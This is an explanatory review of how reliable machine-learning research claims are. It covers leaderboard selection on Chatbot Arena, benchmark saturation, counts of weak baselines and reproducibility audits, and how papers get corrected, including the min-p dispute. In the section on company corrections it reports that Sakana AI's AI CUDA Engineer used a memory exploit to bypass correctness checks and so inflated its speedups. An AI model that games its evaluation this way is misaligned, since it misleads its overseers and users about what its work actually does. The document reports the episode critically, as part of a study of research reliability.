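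Epoch AI started a public series of benchmark reviews in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported on eight benchmarks. One passed, three were flawed, and there was too little information to judge the other four.

### The best of 27 entries

Some leaderboards have no fixed questions that could leak. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type any request, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their direct comparisons.

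*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) described how large companies could still gain an advantage on Chatbot Arena, which let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model privately and then choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This has the same effect as keeping the best of many hyperparameter settings. If all 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

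Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. A developer can use this data to train a model on the kind of requests visitors make. In an experiment, such training more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test.

The site's operators replied that they publish ratings only for models the developer releases, and that every developer is free to test more versions. They also pointed out that the doubled win rate came from a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, not from human votes.

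New votes after the release gradually remove the part of a rating that was due to luck. But picking the visitors' favorite out of 27 versions also tunes the model to the site, and the developer keeps that advantage. A rival that enters only one version is like an untuned baseline. Readers could take this into account if the site listed the number of private versions next to each rating.

The Llama 4 launch also showed that the tested model could differ from the released one. Meta advertised a second-place ranking earned by an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operators said that Meta had not followed the policy as they understood it, and they changed the rules.

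### Secret tests wear out too

Many benchmark developers keep their questions secret to prevent contamination, but this doesn't seem to keep the benchmarks useful for longer. A benchmark is *saturated* when it can no longer distinguish the best models, usually because they all score near the maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which ICML accepted in 2026, and found that nearly half were saturated. Private tests had saturated as fast as public ones. Benchmarks written by experts took longer to saturate than those written by crowdworkers.

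If models reached the top mainly by memorizing leaked answers, private tests should have lasted longer than public ones. They did not, which suggests that much of the improvement is real, at least on the type of question the benchmark contains. This evidence is indirect, because developers may keep a test private when they expect it to attract attention, and companies can train on similar questions without seeing the originals. Secrecy could also keep scores accurate without slowing their rise. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was almost entirely private, and the best score went from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months.

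An alternative is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were open in August 2026. To score, a model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The benchmark therefore needs no answer key, which could contain errors, and no solution can leak unless someone solved a problem in a paper that Bloom doesn't know about. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four models solved none. The benchmark will still change over time, because later models can learn any published solution.

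### When rankings survive

Despite these faults, benchmarks have guided the field through decades of progress. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He defends them by arguing that rankings can be reliable even when absolute scores are misleading.

The best evidence on whether models adapt to a reused test set is still *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019), which tested existing models on newly built versions of two image test sets. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Models that scored higher on the old tests generally lost less. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on ImageNet corresponded to 1.1.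 If years of choosing models by their scores on the same images had adapted them to those images, the newest models would probably have lost the most.

A similar test of language models gave less reassuring results. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The strongest models did about as well on the new questions as on the originals, but accuracy fell by up to 8% in some model families. Models that were better at reproducing the original questions from memory tended to lose more. Because the losses were uneven, a weaker model could have ranked above a better one on the original test. Hardt sees the same danger in unequal training data.

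The defense fails completely for the civil war papers. Recht and colleagues rebuilt test sets that were broadly sound, whereas the leaks in political science favored one kind of model, and correcting them removed its lead. The defense is also weak for models with close scores. On the revised Tier 4, one problem is worth 2.4 points, so a single faulty answer key can decide first place. Stanford HAI describes a model that moved to second place after a benchmark was corrected.

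A stable ranking does not help someone who needs the score itself. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. These decisions depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with rivals. Correcting FrontierMath left the models in a similar order but raised GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems from about a third to nearly three quarters.

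## How common inflated claims are

Most of the failures described so far were found because someone had a reason to look, so they don't show how far to trust a paper that nobody has checked. Estimating that requires a count across a whole field or a random sample of its papers. Several such counts exist, and their headline figures range from 8% to 99%, mostly because they measure different things.

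### Counts of weak baselines

Three studies looked at baselines. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that use neural networks to simulate fluids. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) compared reported results across papers on graph learning, which deals with linked items such as the atoms in a molecule or the pages of a website. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build baselines for neural networks published in leading science journals.

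| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGreivy and Hakim | 76 papers claiming to beat a standard method | Papers with a weak baseline | 79% | Specialists judged a field they already doubted |
| Ritzert | 885 graph-learning papers | Papers with at least one result significantly below an earlier value for the same method | 67.1% | Papers with long tables are more likely to contain one |
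| Ritzert | Comparable results in those papers | Single results below an earlier value | 16.8% | Methods with the same name may differ |
| Ellington and colleagues | 36 prediction tasks | Tasks where the automatic baseline matched or beat the published network | 33% | Only studies with public data qualified |

Physicists describe flowing air or water with partial differential equations, and standard programs solve these approximately on a grid of points. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network can learn from such a program's output and then produce approximate solutions itself, ideally much faster. McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison:

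1. *The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time.* Researchers often time their network against the very accurate program that produced its training data. But the program would also run faster on a coarser grid. Without this rule, a method could appear to be many times faster than itself.
2. *The standard method must be an efficient one.* Some methods are orders of magnitude slower than the best available for the same equation.

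The search, which ended in April 2023, found 82 papers that compared speed or the computation required, and 76 claimed that the network did better. Of those 76, 60 broke at least one rule for fair comparison, 14 appeared to be fair, and two were doubtful. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten papers, using stronger baselines. The standard program beat the network in seven of them. In the most cited paper, the network's advantage fell from up to 1,000 times to 7 times. Another network went from 80 times faster to slightly slower, and a third from 12 times faster to at least 35 times slower.

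They also found signs that negative results go unreported. In a random sample of papers from the field, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results, of which 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. Physics-informed neural networks provided a better test, because researchers in the field know that this popular type of network is slower than standard programs at this job. Only 5 of 60 papers on these networks compared efficiency in the abstract, while 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard programs did so. Readers who rely on abstracts will therefore see mostly positive results, even if every comparison is fair.

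Ritzert didn't re-run anything. A language model extracted 27,723 results on 111 datasets from the papers' tables, and a program checked whether an earlier paper had reported a significantly better value for the same method on the same dataset. To measure how much this mattered, Ritzert calculated how far the better value would move a method towards the best score on record:

(earlier value − value in the paper) ÷ (record − value in the paper)

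For example, if a paper lists a baseline at 80, but an earlier paper had reached 84 with it and the record is 88, the listed score falls short by 4 of the 8 points between it and the record, or 50%. The shortfall was at least 50% in 38.5% of the cases where an earlier paper had reported a better score.

This count could be too low or too high. In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the results the software extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of those it should have. Any result it missed could be the better earlier value that would have exposed a weak baseline. The software could also overcount, because it treats a plain and a specially tuned version of a network as the same method, and it counts any difference between two results as significant if neither is reported with a standard deviation.

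Ellington and colleagues took their tasks from papers published between 2024 and 2026 in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the data for each task and asked for a reasonable baseline. It had to write one script that ran for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors, and it couldn't use pretrained networks or see the test answers. They measured how much of the published network's gain over a trivial predictor, such as always guessing the most common answer, the script recovered:

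(baseline − trivial) ÷ (published network − trivial)

If guessing scores 50%, the published network 90% and the baseline 88%, the baseline has recovered 38 of the network's 40 points above guessing, or 95%. The median over the 36 tasks was 95.5%. The baseline matched or beat the published network on 12 tasks, and recovered less than half of the network's gain over guessing on six.

These baselines are only loosely "simple". Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used boosted decision trees, a well-established method, but 47 used a neural-network library. The experiment mostly shows what half an hour of automated work can achieve. More time might improve the results. A five-hour budget raised the average recovery on nine tasks from 88% to 96%, though with so few tasks the difference could be chance.

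### Why "at least one" rates mislead

Ritzert's two rates describe the same tables, yet one is four times the other. The reason is simple probability. If each baseline figure has a probability p of being too low, independently of the others, then a paper with n figures contains at least one low figure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10%:

| Baseline figures in the paper | Papers with at least one low figure |
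|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 11 | 69% |
| 30 | 96% |

With 11 baseline figures per paper, 69% of papers could understate a baseline even if 90% of all baseline figures were fine. Counting papers also makes a thorough paper look worse than a careless one, because each added baseline is another chance of an understated figure.

Errors within a paper are not independent, because a team that copies an outdated table gets many low figures at once. At a rate of 16.8%, six independent comparisons per paper would be enough to produce Ritzert's 67%. The average paper in the collection has 31 extracted results, so if all of these could be compared and errors were spread evenly, almost every paper should contain a low figure. A third of the papers contain none, which suggests that the errors cluster or that many results had no earlier value to compare with.

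False alarms add up in the same way. Ritzert's significance test allows a 5% error rate, 2.5% in each direction, and doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. Suppose a paper lists 20 good results, each with an equally good earlier value. The chance that at least one earlier value looks significantly better is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. This is another reason to prefer the 16.8%, though it doesn't mean that 40 of the 67 points are false alarms.

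The most extreme figure comes from counting mistakes of any kind. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two conferences and a journal. GPT-5 flagged at least one error in 99.2% of them. A Chinese news article, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), put this number in its headline and applied it to top journals.

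But the number adds almost nothing to the average of 4.66 flagged mistakes per paper. If mistakes fell on papers at random at that rate, 99.1% of papers would have at least one. Many of the mistakes are wrong cross-references or typos that change no result. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had a mistake that might affect how readers interpret or use the results, and even those mistakes don't necessarily make a method look better than it is.

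### Counts of reproducible papers

Other studies tested whether someone could reproduce a paper's results or trace them to its code. A result can be fully reproducible and still inflated because it was compared with a weak baseline, but people often cite these studies' figures in arguments about inflated claims.

In the largest effort, a public challenge in July 2026, 1,221 participants spent 19 days using AI coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers at that year's ICML conference. Abid summarized the challenge for the company Hugging Face in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. In a smaller audit, SAI, a group co-founded by a University of Chicago professor, tried to re-run the 168 papers chosen for talks at the same conference, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*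 (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) used an AI system called AuditOwl to compare papers with their code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) estimated a long-term trend from 56,800 publications.

| Study | Sample | Result | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face challenge (Abid) | 2,226 ICML 2026 papers | At least one claim verified in 51%, at least one falsified or contested in 23% | Participants chose the papers, and an AI judge gave the verdicts |
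| SAI audit (机器之心) | 105 ICML 2026 papers | Over 80% of claims reproduced in 8 papers | The scores include experiments that never ran |
| AuditOwl (Iversen and colleagues) | 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers | Code found for every traced result in 8% | Missing code counts even if the result is right |
| Coakley and colleagues | Empirical papers at five conferences, 2014 to 2024 | Estimated reproducibility rose from 28% to 64% | The estimate rests on re-tests of 22 papers |

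In the Hugging Face challenge, 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. The other 88% did not all fail, because many attempts were inconclusive when material was missing or participants could run only a small-scale test. The rates for "at least one" verified claim and "at least one" falsified claim overlap, since a paper can have both. Participants produced about three reports per paper, so each paper had several chances to receive either verdict.

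Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for either fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, so participants had no reason to prefer one outcome, but they had a reason to work through as many papers as possible. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A comment under a post by ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, describes how this could happen. One participant tested a mathematical claim at the end of the range it covered and found it false, while another tested values inside the range and found it true. The AI judge accepted both reports because each fitted its own evidence.

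The SAI figures depend heavily on what counts as a failure. SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper, but excluding experiments that never started, stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had raises the median to 42% to 50%. The two press accounts also differ on the sample behind the eight successes, which is 105 papers according to 机器之心 and the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims according to 程. SAI did find real misstatements, including a paper that claimed its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters when the released version had trained 6.31%.

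AuditOwl's 8% measures how complete the code is. The system could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 randomly chosen papers, and it reported 609 discrepancies in them. Most were missing pieces of code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. Such a difference can hide an unfair comparison, but it can also be harmless or work against the new method.

The estimate by Coakley and colleagues comes from the opposite direction. They used language models to check whether papers shared their code and used public data, then assumed a fixed success rate for each combination. An earlier study had reproduced 6 of 7 papers with both code and data (86%) and 5 of 15 with data only (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers had both and about 27% had only data, so the estimate is:

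0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%

For 2014, when the shares were 11% and 57%, the same formula gives 28%. The rise therefore reflects a well-documented increase in sharing and the assumption that shared code works as well now as it did for those seven papers. Seven papers is a very small sample, and a 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 7 runs from about 49% to 97%.

The SAI audit suggests that the assumption is too generous, because its median score was far below 86% even for papers with code. But Coakley and colleagues count a paper as reproducible if independent researchers would reach the same conclusions, while SAI scored each claim separately. A paper could easily count as reproducible by their standard and still get a low SAI score.

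### From counts to distrust

These numbers invite a sweeping conclusion, that most reported gains in machine learning are inflated. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. In the fields that researchers have checked, most papers contain a weak baseline.
2. Those fields are typical of machine learning.
3. A weak baseline makes the reported gain false or much too large.
4. The people and AI systems who did the checking were right.
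5. So most reported gains are inflated.

The opening premise holds for fluid simulation and, in the "at least one" sense, for graph learning. The reproduction counts don't establish it because they measured something else, and neither do the results of Ellington and colleagues, who found a matching baseline for only a third of their tasks.

There is little reason to think the checked fields are typical. McGreivy and Hakim studied their own specialty, where the strongest baselines come from another discipline, which many machine learning researchers don't know well. They don't claim their result extends beyond fluid-related equations. In most of machine learning, the baseline is another learning method, which is easier to find but not necessarily well tuned. Even within graph learning, Ritzert found lower rates on a group of datasets with a maintained leaderboard, where authors can look up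 the best known score.

Selection can also hide problems. Re-tests usually need working code and public data, so papers without them are usually not re-tested, and there is no reason to expect those papers to be better. AuditOwl and Bianchi and colleagues used random samples from major venues, but neither re-tuned any baselines. No study seems to have combined a random sample of machine learning papers with properly tuned baselines.

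Whether a weak baseline makes a claim false depends on whether its correct score would beat the new method's. Suppose a table has ten baselines between 70 and 85 and a new method at 87. If the weakest baseline should have scored 78, the new method is still the best, but if the strongest should have scored 88, the claim to a record is false. Ritzert counts the paper towards the 67% in either case and doesn't report how many claimed records would be false.

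The evidence from fluid simulation is much better, because McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten comparisons between machine learning and standard programs. Machine learning's gain shrank in all ten and became a loss in seven. But they mostly picked highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, and standard programs may have less of an advantage on harder ones.

For the 12 tasks in science, a baseline that matches the published network undermines the idea that the task needed that network, but not necessarily the paper's claims. Some papers may have been mainly about understanding a biological process, with prediction as a means to that end. Ellington and colleagues similarly note that equal accuracy does not measure a method's other contributions.

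People have confirmed most of the errors that the AI systems reported. Researchers who examined 120 of AuditOwl's findings judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes their system flagged, or 83%, but it caught only 60% of the 90 errors they planted in their own papers. If that holds in general, the real errors that AI audits miss outnumber the false ones they report. The Hugging Face challenge is less reassuring, since some of its falsifications turned out to be wrong on review.

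A confirmed discrepancy does not by itself confirm that a claim was inflated, and stricter criteria can greatly reduce the count. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an AI audit of 36 papers that led to only 20 human-approved open issues, across ten papers. A later AI reassessment recommended closing 15 of the 20.

In the study by Ellington and colleagues, the instructions that Claude Opus 5 read for most tasks included the published score, and the model may have seen the papers or datasets during training. It couldn't copy the test answers because it had no access to them, but knowing the score to beat, and perhaps the data, gave it an advantage. Ellington and colleagues also compared its scripts' scores with the published ones instead of rerunning each network on their own version of the task. The baseline would therefore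 look too good if their version was easier than the original, and too weak if it was harder.

The argument therefore fails for machine learning as a whole, mainly because nobody has shown that the checked fields are typical. But it gives good support for the narrower claim that most speedups reported in fluid simulation research up to early 2023 were probably too large.

### What range the evidence allows

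It is harder to say how many of those speedups were false, meaning the network was not faster at all. McGreivy and Hakim showed this for seven of the 76 papers, or 9%. If the seven-in-ten rate from their re-runs held for all 60 papers with a weak baseline, the share would be 55%. If all 60 speedups were false, it would be 79%. A figure near the middle seems most plausible, but the evidence rules out little of the range.

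In leading science journals, a quickly built baseline does at least as well as the neural network in a third of cases, by the best estimate. That estimate comes from only 36 tasks, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 20% to 50%, which doesn't account for how Ellington and colleagues selected the tasks. For recommender systems, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues re-tested seven neural methods in 2019, too few for a useful percentage. In graph learning, about one in six comparable results is too low, and the share of false state-of-the-art claims is unknown.

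These figures can't be averaged into a single rate for the whole field. Adding them would count some papers more than once, because a paper can have several faults. The figures also leave out fragile leads and leakage, and neither Oh nor Kapoor and Narayanan measured what share of published claims either problem affects.

Nobody seems to have estimated how common inflated claims are in language-model research, which now gets most of the money and attention, or in the comparisons that AI companies publish with new models. Nor does anyone seem to have measured the average size of the inflation across fields, or how often it is deliberate.

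Cost is one reason for these gaps. 机器之心 reports SAI's estimate that fully re-running the experiments in a paper chosen for a talk at ICML 2026 would cost a median of about $8,900 in rented computing. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost over $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. These estimates cover only the original experiments, not any further tuning of the baselines.

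## How a wrong claim is corrected or withdrawn

When a claim fails a re-test, the original paper usually stays published. Whether later readers learn of the problem depends on who makes the correction and where they post it.

### Where a correction appears

A journal can retract an article, even if its authors object, by publishing a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on it. The article normally stays online with a "retracted" label and a link to the notice. Most machine learning researchers publish at conferences instead, and also post their papers on arXiv, a free server for preprints. Authors can replace an arXiv paper with a new version or withdraw it. Withdrawing a paper adds a final version that contains a notice instead of the text, but anyone can still open the earlier versions.

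| Route | Who can use it | What stays on the record | Would a reader of the original see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal retraction | The publisher | The article, its label and the notice | Yes, on the journal's site |
| New version on arXiv | The authors | All versions, with the newest shown first | Yes, but they may not notice what changed |
| Withdrawal on arXiv | The authors | The notice and the earlier versions | Yes on arXiv, but not in the conference proceedings |
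| Note in the code repository | The people who maintain the code | A dated note | Only if they look at the code |
| Comment on OpenReview, a site for public peer review | Anyone, if the conference allows it | The comment, near the reviews | Only if they open that page |
| Later paper | Anyone | A separate paper | Only if they search for it |
| Company statement | The company | Whatever the company leaves online | Depends on where the company posts it |

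Authors and publishers can change the page that readers open, but critics usually can't. Readers who don't already suspect a problem with the gzip classifier, for example, can easily miss Opitz's paper on it. Code fixes also leave published papers unchanged. DeepSpeed's maintainers adopted a bug fix from Limozin and colleagues, which protected future experiments but did not correct the papers whose baselines the bug had weakened.

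### Why a weak baseline rarely leads to a retraction

The largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a paper after acceptance, and no way to attach a correction to one, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. Authors can withdraw a paper but rarely do, even after admitting a mistake. The ACL Anthology, which publishes the papers of the main natural language processing conferences, does have procedures for corrections and retractions.

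The power to retract papers would probably do little about weak baselines. Journals mainly retract papers for fraud and for errors that make the findings unreliable. With a weak baseline, the numbers may all be correct and only the comparison unfair, so an editor would have to decide how much tuning would have been enough before retracting the paper. A published comment or correction suits this fault better.

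Critics also have little reason to publish what they find. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher, Jordan, who found that a paper had compared its new optimizer with a badly tuned baseline. Jordan said that the research community would not value a publication about this, and reported it only on Twitter. Another critic, Kirsch, chose the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) because it invites reproducibility studies, but still had to argue hard with indifferent reviewers.

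Reviewers would find it hard to catch more errors before publication. They are unpaid and have only a few weeks, and NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore prefer to improve what happens after publication.

### Two disputed prize papers

Schaeffer and colleagues support their proposal with examples of prominent work that other researchers have contested. In three of the five main examples, the challengers include some of the proposal's co-authors, who know the disputes well but are also parties to them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce.

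The first example is *Privacy for Free*, by Dong, Zhao and Lyu, which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML in 2022. It concerns dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller set of artificial examples. The paper used a proof and simulated attacks to argue that a model trained only on the artificial examples reveals less about the people in the original data. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied that the method was no more private than a naive baseline, that a standard method for private training was better, and that the proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion.

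Dong and colleagues had presented condensation as a replacement for the data generators that others used to protect privacy, which is a narrower claim than saying it beats every private training method. This partly answers the complaint about the baseline, but not the one about the proof.

The second example is D-Adaptation, a method for setting an optimizer's learning rate automatically, which won the same award in 2023. Defazio and Mishchenko claimed a better mathematical guarantee than earlier methods of this kind. They also reported that the method matched hand-tuned learning rates on more than a dozen problems. Francesco Orabona, a co-author of the proposal, objected that the core contribution was eight years old and that similar algorithms already had stronger guarantees. If Orabona is right, Defazio and Mishchenko missed prior work, but their experimental results could still stand.

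### The min-p dispute

The proposal came with an example submission, a critique of a paper on language model sampling that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a sampler picks one of the tokens. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied but less coherent, and many samplers limit the loss of coherence by excluding the least likely tokens. Top-p, a popular sampler, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a fixed share, such as 90%.

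*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposed *min-p*, a sampling method that excludes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a setting of 0.1, the cutoff is 5% if the most likely token has a probability of 50%, and 1% if it has a probability of 10%. Min-p therefore allows more variety when no token has a high probability. The paper reported better quality and diversity than other samplers and had the 18th-highest review score at the conference.

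Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and disputed nearly all of it:

- *Missing baseline.* Human raters had scored three samplers, but the paper reported only min-p and top-p. It left out basic sampling, which excludes no tokens. These scores made up a third of the data.
- *Pooled results.* The paper claimed that min-p was better "across all settings" on the basis of one test of all the scores together. The critics made 12 separate comparisons in the high-diversity condition. Min-p was significantly better in five, and in only one after a correction for the number of tests.
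- *Unequal tuning.* In one experiment, min-p had about twice as many settings tried as top-p and ten times as many as basic sampling. The critics spent about 6,000 hours of graphics processor time on school mathematics problems, giving each sampler the same number of tries. The samplers then did about equally well on most models.

The critics left out the low-diversity condition partly because Nguyen and colleagues had called it "quite experimental". In that condition, top-p was set to 0.1, which the critics considered a poor choice.

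Nguyen and colleagues responded to much of this. They added the missing scores to a table and ran a second study with human raters, in which they raised top-p's low-diversity setting to 0.9. The reviewed paper had also claimed that about 50,000 GitHub repositories, with a combined 1.1 million stars (users' bookmarks), used min-p. The team removed these figures, which came from a search for the term "min-p" that also finds unrelated projects.

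Part of the original claim also holds up. The one comparison that remained significant was for quality at the highest temperature, and results in the second study also favored min-p under some high-temperature conditions. Nguyen and colleagues had said that other samplers perform poorly at high temperatures. The critics answer that even min-p produced better text at lower temperatures, so it offers nothing to users who only want the best text. It may still help users who need a high temperature for another reason, but it isn't better in every setting.

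In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) objects that Nguyen and colleagues changed their paper after the reviewers had finished, including in the March 15, 2025 revision that added the missing scores. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged some of the changes in an OpenReview comment that Schaeffer considers misleading and incomplete. The final paper is more accurate than the reviewed one, but the reviewers never assessed the new material. The paper's official page links to the paper and its citation details but not to the critique.

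### The proposed track and the one that NeurIPS adopted

The proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track would let the main conferences publish critiques of earlier papers. Unlike a reproducibility track, it would also cover papers whose results anyone can reproduce but whose conclusions are wrong. Reviewers would check whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and important. The criticized authors would have a role in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because researchers similarly had too little incentive to work on them.

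Schaeffer and colleagues discuss three objections to a special track for refutations. The first is that the main track already accepts good critiques. A 2021 paper questioning progress in reinforcement learning won an award there, although some of the work it criticized was six years old by then. The second is that a special track could attract nitpicking and hostile campaigns against well-known authors. The third is that refutations can also be wrong. Strict review would help with the last two problems, but it needs qualified reviewers, and Schaeffer and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that conferences don't have enough.

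To keep out petty disputes, the rules would also exclude critiques that only concern attribution, such as the one about Swish, which only questioned the credit for the formula. They might allow Orabona's complaint about D-Adaptation, because it also concerned the strength of the mathematical result.

No major conference seems to have created this track. Instead, NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) an official track for 2026. Joelle Pineau started the challenge at ICLR in 2018, and it became a popular exercise for students. *MLRC 2026*, the track's announcement, says that reproducibility studies "are not easily rewarded" by a field that values novelty, and that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

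According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the track accepts work on whether published claims can be reproduced and whether they carry over to other settings, as well as tools for checking papers and studies of reproducibility across a field. TMLR must accept a paper first, and a committee then checks that it suits the track. Authors present their papers at NeurIPS, but the proceedings don't include them.

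| | Proposed track | NeurIPS track in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Misleading or wrong claims, even if reproducible | Reproducibility and generalization, whatever the outcome |
| Who reviews | The conference, with input from the criticized authors | TMLR, followed by a check for suitability |
| Link from the original paper | Yes | Not mentioned in the call |
| Papers open to criticism | Influential papers, with no fixed dates | Papers from 2025 onward |

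MLRC (2026) lists the 16 papers accepted for the track's first year, which are scheduled for presentation on December 10. Most appear to re-examine a single method, and two of those methods are each the subject of two papers by separate teams. The committee seems to apply the date limit loosely, since two of the papers revisit XFeat and B2T, image-analysis methods from 2024.

The min-p critique is among the 16 and won an Outstanding Paper Award, so the new track can accept an outright refutation. The critique was presented at a major conference about a year and a half after it first appeared. The track does not provide a link from the original paper to the critique, so a reader who finds the min-p paper first still has to search for the critique.

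### Two companies correct themselves

Companies often announce results on their own websites, where no conference or journal can intervene. In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, presented the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the website Hackster, reported the company's claim that the kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in the PyTorch library.

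Users began testing the kernels within days, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. The evaluation was supposed to check that each kernel gave the right answer and then measure its speed, but the AI system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the check. Without that check, a kernel can score well by skipping most of the calculation.

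In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana AI admitted the fault, apologized and thanked the user who had found it. It said it had closed many of the loopholes and was revising its results. Its chief executive, David Ha, expected the true speedup to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report. A 100% gain means twice as fast, so the best-case speedup had fallen from 100 times to about two.

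Sakana AI later released a replacement paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, with a new benchmark that was harder to exploit. Its abstract mentions "exploitable loopholes" as a weakness of existing benchmarks. The web address of the original announcement now leads to this paper, so someone who follows an old link gets better information but may not realize that the company ever claimed a hundredfold gain. Hackster handled this better by keeping its article and adding the admission at the top.

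On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, claiming progress on 372 problems. The next day, it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, for example to repair proofs or clarify assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

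These were withdrawals by the author, not retractions, since no publisher was involved. OpenAI documented them well, announcing them in the repository that holds the manuscripts and attaching an explanation of the gap to each of the three. The decision to withdraw was also easier than most in machine learning, because an argument that depends on a wrong sign fails, and nobody has to judge how much tuning would have been fair.

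Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, were withdrawn, but this is not an error rate, because nobody could have read them all carefully in a day. An OpenAI spokesperson described the corrections as part of an iterative process and said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians. A group of professional mathematicians replied that nobody had asked for this work, and called the release of so many documents at once a display of power. Quick corrections don't resolve that complaint, because outsiders still have to do much of the checking.

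### When the refutation is wrong

A re-test can also fail because the critic made a mistake. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a 2024 paper by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, proposed a way to make image classifiers more robust to small changes designed to fool them. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a refutation that initially said the method was not robust. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Zhang's group later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Some of the falsifications in the ICML 2026 reproduction challenge were also wrong.

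The min-p critics also made a mistake. They copied a command from the notebook that Nguyen and colleagues provided and used it for every model, although its prompt format was meant for Llama models. The error was found only because the critics showed their results to Nguyen and colleagues, who noticed it. The critics repeated the experiments with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now came out ahead on two models.

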